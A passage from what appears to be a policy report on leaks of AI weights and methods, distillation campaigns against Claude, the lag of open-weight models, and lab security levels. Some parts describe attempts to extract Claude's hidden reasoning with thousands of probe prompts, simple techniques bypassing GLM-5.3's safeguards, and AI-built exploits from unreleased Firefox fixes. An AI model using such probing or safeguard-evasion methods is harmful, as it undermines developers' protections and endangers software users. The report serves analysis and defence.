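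In the July 2025 xAI incident described in the first section, the government employee accidentally published a key that let others use the models, rather than a copy of the code or weights.

### How often weights, code and know-how appear

Leaving aside Apple's dispute over hardware and the key to xAI's models, these cases make seven incidents.

| Developer and date | What left | Who let it out or took it | Who received it | How it came to light |
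|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Know-how: documents on AI chips and supercomputers | An employee | No proof that anyone else got the files | Tip from outside |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Know-how: staff discussions | A hacker | Unknown | Insiders told journalists |
| Meta, 2023 | Weights | Somebody with a copy | Anyone | Public posting |
| Mistral, 2024 | Weights of an older model | A customer's employee | Anyone | Public posting |
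| xAI, 2025 (alleged) | Know-how: confidential files | A departing engineer | No proof that anyone else got the files | Security review after the engineer left |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Source code | Anthropic, by mistake | Anyone | Users noticed |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Source code | Anthropic, by mistake | Anyone | Users noticed |

Three of the seven cases involved know-how, two involved weights, and two involved code. Seven cases are too few to estimate a rate, and the categories overlap, since documents about a computing system may include code. The sample also leaves out conversations between friends at different companies, the most common way know-how leaks, because they don't lead to lawsuits or news stories. The true share of know-how is therefore probably much higher than three in seven.

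The figure for weights may also mislead because it covers only the kind of leak that is easiest to notice. Both leaks became known because somebody put the files on a public website, which a thief who kept a stolen model for private use would not have done. Both also involved recipients who shared the files, so they provide little evidence of how well developers protect weights that they share with nobody.

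Distillation does not appear in the table, because the copier never obtains the original weights, code or documents.

### Why silence is weak evidence

Google's experience with Ding shows how much a well-defended company can miss. He started uploading documents in May 2022, and Google learned the extent of it only 19 months later, after an outsider contacted the company. Google's software records about six million uploads and downloads from company devices every day, so one employee's files are easy to overlook. Ding also carelessly promoted his plans on stage.

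Companies that discover a theft also have reasons to keep it secret. An announcement could alarm customers and investors, invite other attackers and show the thief what the company knows. A lawsuit would force the company to describe the stolen secret to a court.

The law does not always require AI developers to disclose thefts. US securities rules require a listed company to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The company makes that decision itself, and the government can delay disclosure for national security reasons. Under California's 2025 law on frontier AI, developers must report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury.

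Governments may stay silent too. An agency that learned of a theft by listening to a foreign intelligence service would risk losing that source if it disclosed the theft. American codebreakers helped identify Soviet atomic spies, for example, but kept their success secret for decades.

An invented example shows how little silence should change a person's mind. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has stolen a leading model's weights, and that such a theft would have an 80% chance of staying out of the news. If no theft occurred, there would of course be no confirmed report. The chance of theft, given the silence, is then

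(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 26%

The absence of reports has lowered the estimate by only four percentage points. If only 20% of thefts stayed hidden, it would have lowered the estimate to 8%. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often such a theft would become public.

There are some reasons to think that a serious theft would become public. Newspapers reported the OpenAI intrusion within about a year and a half, although the company had decided not to announce it, and hundreds of people at a large developer might hear of a serious theft. Users recognised Mistral's model from its answers, and they might also recognise a stolen model that a company sold under its own name. Such exposure is more likely for an old theft, or one that led to a public product, than for a recent theft by an intelligence service that used the model only for its own work.

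## Copying a model by training on its answers

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. The incidents in the last section did not include it because the copier takes no internal files. The copier gets the answers through the same interface as paying customers, without needing to break in.

### How distillation works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, a strong model, the teacher, might give "Canberra" a probability of 90% and "Sydney" 6%. In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, a weaker model, the student, learns to match all of these probabilities, including those of tokens the teacher did not choose.

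Customers of a closed model usually see only "Canberra". In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, explained that copying through an interface therefore means training on synthetic data, which is text that another model wrote. The student reads the teacher's answer and tries to predict each token. Its error on a token is

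error = −ln(probability the student gave to that token)

If the student gives "Canberra" a probability of 40%, the error is 0.92. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the error, which falls to 0.22 when the probability reaches 80%. One answer teaches the student very little, but millions of long solutions to programming problems teach it how the teacher tends to approach them. The copier decides which abilities to acquire by choosing the questions.

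Developers routinely and openly use this technique. They distil their own large models into cheaper ones, OpenAI offers business customers tools for it, and the Allen Institute used it to build its open-weight model Olmo 3. The dispute is about rivals who copy a model against its owner's wishes.

Such copying is hard to spot because a single request looks harmless. Anthropic gave the example of a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which any customer might write. Such a prompt becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

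### What rivals use the answers for

Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict an enormous amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitates a smaller set of very good solutions. In reinforcement learning, it attempts difficult problems and receives a reward when it succeeds. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four ways to use a stronger model in this process.

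| Use | What the stronger model provides | Where it enters training |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | New tasks, scenarios and sample answers | Pre-training and fine-tuning, and as problems for reinforcement learning |
| Reasoning traces | The step-by-step working behind an answer | Pre-training and fine-tuning |
| Data cleaning | Removal of duplicates, errors and poor examples | Pre-training and fine-tuning |
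| Grading | Judgements of whether the student's attempts succeeded | Reinforcement learning |

The student imitates the teacher's own words only when it trains on synthetic data or reasoning traces. When the teacher cleans data or grades answers, it improves the data and feedback the student learns from. A capable grader becomes more valuable as tasks get harder. Checking that 1 + 2 = 3 takes little skill, but judging whether someone has moved a large program into another programming language without breaking any feature takes a lot.

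Reasoning traces are especially useful for copying a model, so several American developers hide or summarise them, which also makes their models harder for outside researchers to study. Rivals keep looking for ways to get the hidden reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lab that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way to get Claude to reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

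### The campaigns that developers reported in 2026

Anthropic's accusation of February 2026, mentioned in the first section, covered over 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release.

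Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. The labs got access through resellers that control large numbers of fraudulent accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

Other developers made similar complaints. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways to get around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google reported one campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at reasoning traces.

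*Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported in June on a letter from Anthropic to two US senators. In the letter, Anthropic said operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic was giving much larger figures.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
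|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The two Alibaba figures overlap, so they can't be added together. They average about 640,000 exchanges a day in the spring and 1.6 million a day from May to July. Alibaba may have expanded its campaign, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising Alibaba's accounts.

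An exchange is also not the same as a piece of training data. Most of Zhipu's traffic went into cleaning up material it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude as an ordinary programming assistant to help build its training systems. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as their own, and saved at least some of these exchanges for training. On the other hand, the table leaves out whatever Anthropic missed and everything the labs took from other American models.

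Some labs obtained Claude's answers without questioning it themselves. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company.

On 8 September, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced a joint advisory with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA that accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling US models. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. They said the campaigns had run since late 2024 and targeted Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They acknowledged that distillation is common but objected to the scale and purpose of these campaigns.

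The agencies also said that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data it got through distillation, according to The Next Web's summary in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness".

### What the companies and Chinese officials replied

The companies have said very little. None of the three labs that Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Alibaba did not immediately respond in June, and none of the six companies in the September advisory answered requests for comment.

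After American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build its Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce replied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations lacked evidence and legal backing. It pointed out that Chinese models appear very soon after American ones, and said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the September advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

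The short gap between releases is weak evidence that Chinese labs made the same advances independently, because a lab that can redirect its copying within a day of a new release could also produce a short gap. The charge of a double standard is stronger. American developers face lawsuits from authors and artists for training on their work without permission. They can also distil Chinese open-weight models, although the makers of those models chose to let anyone download them.

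The accusers also have interests at stake. Anthropic competes with these labs and supports restrictions on selling chips to China. It also holds the account records behind its figures. It says technical data linked some accounts to particular researchers, and that other companies saw the same operators on their own services.

Chinese documents provide better evidence that the practice is real. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents, job advertisements and government records. In one of the papers, from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and made 10,750 training examples for a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba's researchers described in 2025 how they used two OpenAI models to produce training material in languages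 other than Chinese. These projects were small and public, so they do not confirm the numbers in the American accusations.

Distillation is not illegal in itself, though it can breach OpenAI's and Anthropic's contract terms, which restrict using their models' output to train competitors. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese regulators told American officials that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting on intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

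### How much ability a student keeps

DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model, R1, into several sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compares the results. Size here means active parameters, the weights a model uses for each token. AIME and MATH consist of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA of very difficult multiple-choice science questions.

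| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student nearly matched its teacher in mathematics but scored about nine points lower in science. The smallest still solved most of the MATH problems, but its GPQA score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A small model seems able to learn procedures for solving familiar kinds of problems, but not wide knowledge. Epoch AI also noted that OpenAI's small "mini" models often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts.

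These results are probably better than a rival could expect from copying a closed model, since DeepSeek owned the teacher and could use all of its reasoning. The table also leaves out the students' scores before distillation. To estimate the gain, Epoch AI compared the computing power needed in pre-training to reach the same scores with and without distillation. Distillation reduced it severalfold for GPQA and at least a hundredfold for MATH.

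A copier that only wants good scores in mathematics can therefore save a lot of computing power, but one that wants a generally capable model saves much less. Epoch AI found two broader comparisons. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size while training on about a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only one of the reasons. People comparing GPT-5 head-to-head with the smaller GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI guessed from this patchy evidence that distillation cuts the computing power needed for a wide range of abilities severalfold.

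Distillation does not make up for the difference in resources. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If, for example, distillation made a rival's computing power go four times as far, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to 2.5-fold. The rival could get close to the frontier but would still struggle to overtake the leading labs.

### How much distillation explains

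American officials and people who know the Chinese labs disagree about how much copying has helped the labs. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Lambert also doubted in February that distillation was crucial. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. That was enough to improve a model meaningfully, since the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 contained 20 billion. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He also warned that a teacher model's answers sometimes make a student model worse for unexpected reasons, so working out how to use them is itself a research problem.

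DeepSeek's traffic in two weeks of July was about 80 times what Anthropic had attributed to it in February. On Lambert's assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. But Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. The labs seem to have had plenty of data well before the summer, and a student model would not improve in proportion to the extra data.

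Reinforcement learning is a bigger obstacle than the amount of data. In this stage of training, a model has to learn from its own attempts, because another model's solutions contain steps it would rarely take itself. According to Interconnects, producing these attempts uses most of the computing power in this stage, and a rival cannot get them from Claude. The rival needs its own chips and practice problems, and reliable ways to check the answers.

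Copied solutions help at the beginning, because a model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from. A rival could manage without them, though less efficiently. DeepSeek showed this with a version of R1 that began reinforcement learning straight after pre-training, without worked examples to imitate. That version also learned to reason, though its results were somewhat rougher.

Human experts are another source of examples. American developers pay companies such as Scale AI to provide them, and China has many people who could do similar work. But China's industry for such data is relatively underdeveloped, which CNAS takes as a sign that Chinese labs depend on distillation. The labs may have neglected expert data simply because copying was cheaper, in which case they could develop this source if they lost access to American models.

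A strong model can improve the reinforcement learning stage by grading another model's attempts instead of supplying them, which makes the argument about that stage less decisive. Lambert thought it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek had used Claude as a grader in a live training run, because DeepSeek spread its requests over so many accounts. Anthropic has since reported that Alibaba used Claude to help build the environments in which Alibaba's models practise, which is a less direct way for a stronger model to help with this stage.

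The Shanghai researchers who copied o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original research, much as stolen designs seem to have discouraged research in East Germany. But a student can overtake its teacher. According to Lambert, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of its larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it so well from Opus.

### Why nobody can measure the effect yet

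A clean test would be to train the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the copied data and once without it. CNAS explains that outsiders cannot do this because they would need the original model, its private training data, and the copied answers, whose traces are scattered among several American companies. Even then, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the result might not apply to later models because labs keep changing how they use the answers.

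Chinese models come closest to American models in science and programming and lag on abstract puzzles. Copying the skills that are easiest to extract would produce this pattern, but so would spending limited resources on the skills that customers pay for. The pattern therefore does not settle the question either.

CNAS still thinks the evidence justifies action. It argues that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if all this effort brought them nothing. Their behaviour does suggest that they expect to gain more than they spend. But querying a model is cheap compared with building a data centre, so even a modest gain could justify the expense.

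White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in April that the copies do not match the full abilities of the originals but sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A partial copy can still do harm. Anthropic found that distillation can improve a model's dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. The original developer's safeguards also do not carry over to the copy.

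### Why selling access is a leak

Whenever a developer sells access to a model, the customer gets some of the model's capabilities through its answers, even if the weights are perfectly secure, and the developer cannot take those answers back. Osmonbekov (2026) notes that current American export controls do not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation, so a Chinese lab that cannot buy enough advanced chips may still train on the answers of a model that runs on them.

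Developers can make copying slower and more expensive. Anthropic now looks for the organisation behind a group of accounts instead of banning them one by one, and it shows only a summary of Claude's reasoning. When Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, stronger safeguards led it to give up and switch to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. One developer can therefore do only so much, because a rival can switch to a less protected model.

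Some requests never pass through the developer's own systems. Amazon, for instance, sells access to Claude through its cloud service and promises customers that it does not share their inputs or the model's outputs with model developers. If a copying campaign is spread over several such services, each company sees only part of the evidence.

Defences also affect honest customers. The September advisory suggested that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web pointed out that a customer wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

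The most reliable defence is not to sell the model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the general public cannot use. But a developer that withholds its best model gives up the revenue that pays for the next one, and Interconnects expected no leading lab to stop selling API access any time soon. Rivals can start copying any model on general sale the day it is released.

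## How far closed models stay ahead and what the time buys

Closed models are still ahead of open-weight ones, despite theft, hiring, gossip and distillation. Most estimates from 2026 put the lead at two to seven months, and tests with secret questions put it as high as ten.

### How to measure the lag

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking the best open-weight model's score on a test and finding how long ago a closed model first reached that score.

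*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open-weight and closed models with an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were published on 4 November 2026, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. By then the best closed model on sale, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

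The lag grows by a day every day and drops when somebody publishes a better open-weight model. It was 71 days when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 days when DeepSeek-R1 came out and 95 days when Kimi K3 did. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December 2026.

This method shows how long open-weight models took to reach 337, but not how long they will need to reach 368.

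### What the measurements found

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it found that open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of about three months since the start of 2023. For each day from January to May 2026, it then measured how long the closed frontier had been clearly ahead of the best open-weight model available. The average was four months. The gap in scores was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

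Others have measured particular skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. The best closed models managed tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight ones. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles about every 5.5 months, so the lag is

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

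*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking skills. AISI gave models 70 short security tasks and also let them attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a hacking version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test in which models work out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photos of it half-built.

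| Measurement | Period | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| General index, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Nine public tests | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private tests | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Length of tasks, Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
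| Hacking skills, AISI | Models released by June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking skills, Barry | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| General index, Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

### Why the figures differ

The estimates vary partly with the rule for deciding when a model has caught up. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as level if the closed model's advantage could plausibly be noise. If it required a higher score instead, its estimate of the gap would rise from four months to six. The two general indexes also disagree about Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI rated it level with the best closed model of its time, while Raschka found it 71 days behind.

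The choice of test matters more. Developers can build practice tasks that closely resemble a public test, but this is harder when the questions are private. Open-weight models do relatively worse on private tests, which suggests that their makers train harder towards the public ones. If so, private tests give a better idea of the lag in real work.

Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty installation can lower scores unnoticed. OpenAI had access to one of the private mathematics tests, and this may have raised its models' scores.

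Ordinary use suggests that open-weight models are further behind than public scores indicate. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the team's own selection of tests, but that the team still preferred Fable for their daily work. They thought this was partly because Anthropic had built better products around its model.

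None of these measurements covers models that a developer has finished but not released. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 was ready 218 days before OpenAI released it. Suppose a company finishes a model four months before selling it, and an open-weight developer matches it four months after the sale. The measured lag is four months, but the company has had the ability for eight. Open-weight developers also hold models back before publishing them, so the true lead exceeds the measured lag only by the difference between the two delays.

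### Whether the gap is closing

The measurements differ on whether the gap is growing. Epoch AI found a slightly larger gap in 2026 than before, although it had changed how it calculated the average. On the 17 public and private tests in the table, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. In hacking, however, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models from most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months for models from 2026.

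Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap moves in cycles. A closed lab pulls ahead with a breakthrough, then the others work out how it was done. They divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. Matching OpenAI's first reasoning model took 8.5 months. In the current era of models that work as agents, it took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

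Three eras are little evidence of a trend, and a fall from 8.5 months to 6 is not a halving. Mozilla's figures also imply convergence, since the length of task that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months. If open-weight and closed models both kept improving at their current rates, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But forecasts of this kind have a poor record. In *Prediction*, Dborin used a chart of the gap to forecast that an open-weight model at the frontier would appear on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found a lag of 93 days.

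### What the gap leaves out

The lag already includes the effect of leaks, so it does not show how much time labs gain by staying closed. A lag of four months could mean that open-weight developers learn nothing from closed labs and catch up on their own in that time. By the formula for the expected lead, it could also mean that they would need a year on their own but can copy what they need in six months on average. Better security would not lengthen the lead in the first case and could triple it in the second.

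The gap is also a poor measure of the closed labs' lead over one another. In Epoch AI's data from the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, scored 152. The differences among the three companies are smaller than the margin of error, although each hides its weights and methods from the other two. The companies may be level because methods leak between them, or because they have similar resources and make the same discoveries.

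A state that stole a leading model would have it immediately, but public tests would not show this either unless the state released the model or sold access to it.

### How much of the lead is computing power

Closed labs have far more chips than the makers of open-weight models, so they might stay ahead even if they published their methods. Epoch AI considers computing power the main factor in who can compete at the frontier. Most open-weight developers near the frontier are Chinese. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

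A lab with a tenth of the leading labs' computing power can try to use it more efficiently by inventing new methods, rebuilding the leaders' methods or distilling their models. According to Epoch AI, the first two do little to narrow the gap because the leading labs can do the same. They also employ excellent researchers, and they can study their rivals' papers and open-weight models. If a new method makes everyone's chips twice as productive, the leaders still have a tenfold advantage. Distillation helps the weaker labs more, but probably not enough to close the gap.

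The difference in computing power suggests a larger gap, though. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much computing power to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later. GPT-5 scored 150 and Kimi K2.5 scored 148. Epoch AI's researchers estimated that better methods halved the computing power needed for the same performance every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, progress between the two releases would explain a factor of about 1.6. Copying, better data or practice on public tests would have to explain the remaining factor of seven. The calculation is rough because Epoch AI labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

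Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute, also found it "surprising" that the difference in computing power had not widened the closed models' lead, according to the website 4o4-ai's summary of his Interconnects article *My bets on open models, mid-2026*. He added that closed models tend to be more robust than open-weight models with similar scores.

Closed models' lead may grow. American companies are building data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars, while export controls limit the chips that Chinese labs can buy. The leading labs can also use their best models to speed up their research. Epoch AI quotes the head of Zhipu as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. If it widens, the closed labs' secrecy will not necessarily be the reason.

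### How fast rivals rebuild a new idea

Outsiders can sometimes develop their own version of a lab's breakthrough without knowing all the details. Google's DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, at the end of 2020. A small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. According to Epoch AI, the team knew the broad design of AlphaFold 2 but not its exact architecture or training techniques, which DeepMind published the day RoseTTAFold came out.

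AlphaFold 2's predictions had an average accuracy score of 90% in the field's main competition, and RoseTTAFold, the copy, would have scored about 80%. RoseTTAFold probably needed less than half as much computing power to train. A few public hints were enough to get most of the way to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and the details that DeepMind withheld may have accounted for the remaining ten points.

Reasoning models spread even faster. After OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, several labs released their own within months, some of them with much less computing power. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic rebuilt the technique in about two weeks. DeepSeek-R1 came out 130 days after the o1 announcement, so most of OpenAI's head start came from the ten months before it, when OpenAI had said nothing. Once OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, its rivals knew where to spend their effort.

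A rival that understood a new model's methods on release day would still need perhaps three months to train a model with them. A developer with a four-month lead would therefore lose only about one month of it by publishing its methods that day, but would lose the whole lead at once by publishing the weights. This is a reason to guard weights more carefully than methods after a release, and to guard methods most carefully before it.

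### What a few months are worth to a company

Customers pay considerably more for the newest models. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open-weight model cost 60% as much as the closed leader and scored three points lower. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on the AISI security tasks that both models always solved. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual revenue since May 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a new model every 51 days on average, so a four-month lead over open-weight models covers two or three releases.

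The same four months would not cover the six months of safety work in Bostrom's example. If another closed lab were only weeks behind, a company could not use even those four months unless it agreed with its closest competitors to pause together. Their lead over everyone else would then limit how long they could wait.

### What defenders did with their head start

The clearest attempt to use a lead for protection began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, it was the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. Anthropic expected other models to gain the same ability, so it gave Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, to let them find and repair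 flaws in important software before that happened.

They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, after getting access to the model, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months.

It is less clear how much of this required Mythos Preview. Ho (2026) reviewed the public evidence for Epoch AI in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was uncertain. Defenders most needed to find flaws, so they might have achieved some of the same results with models already on sale. A large, organised search for bugs would probably have found many in any case.

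The head start lasted about five months. On 14 August the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained through practice to find security flaws. Z.ai considered the model so capable that it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities, but trailed both at turning them into attacks.

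By late September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. In their simulated attempts, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which is a reason to treat the comparison with caution, but AISI had also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models. Anyone who has the weights can usually remove the safeguards.

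GLM-5.3 had probably not fully caught up. Barry placed it six to seven months behind the closed frontier. It was released in August, so that would put it level with the closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In June, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, had judged GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. But an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the target.

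### The gap between a repair and an update

Fixes for security flaws in Firefox can become public before users get the updated browser. Until then, an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw and attack people who still have the old version. This used to take scarce expertise, but when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, the model built working attacks from eight of them.

In October, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reported that an open-weight model could do this too. In Epoch AI's test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, using fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The attacks required only one click from the victim. Bogaart and colleagues note that Firefox has over 200 million users. They describe this as a controlled test, so it is not evidence that anyone had carried out such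 an attack.

The two tests show that an ability Anthropic had restricted in April was available to anyone for the price of a laptop six months later. They used different repairs, so they do not show which model is better. Mozilla had repaired hundreds of bugs in the meantime, but the weakness remained because attackers can use each new repair as a clue until the update reaches users.

A head start does more good if defenders use it to change how they work as well as to fix the flaws they find, because the next version of Firefox will contain new ones. If Mozilla could deliver each update as soon as the repair became public, attackers would lose the chance to exploit the flaw between the two, whichever model they used, and this protection would last after the lead had gone.

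Other defenders were under pressure by then. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October", and cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were strained. Lambert thought this looked like the system working, because more people were hurrying to repair the internet's software. No one can tell from the disclosures how many flaws criminals found first, or whether they used open-weight models. We also can't observe what would have happened if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, which would have given both attackers and defenders five months less to prepare.

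## How well the labs are protected and what stronger protection requires

How long a closed lab stays ahead depends partly on how hard it is to steal from. In December 2026, two people familiar with outside assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at about the middle of RAND's five-level security scale. At that level they can probably keep out criminals, but not the intelligence service of a powerful state.

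### RAND's five levels

The scale of security levels comes from RAND's report on protecting weights (2024), which sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into one operation. Each security level should stop the attacker class with the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept these classes when they extended the scale to methods in 2026.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
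|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyists | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading intelligence agencies in their standard operations | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
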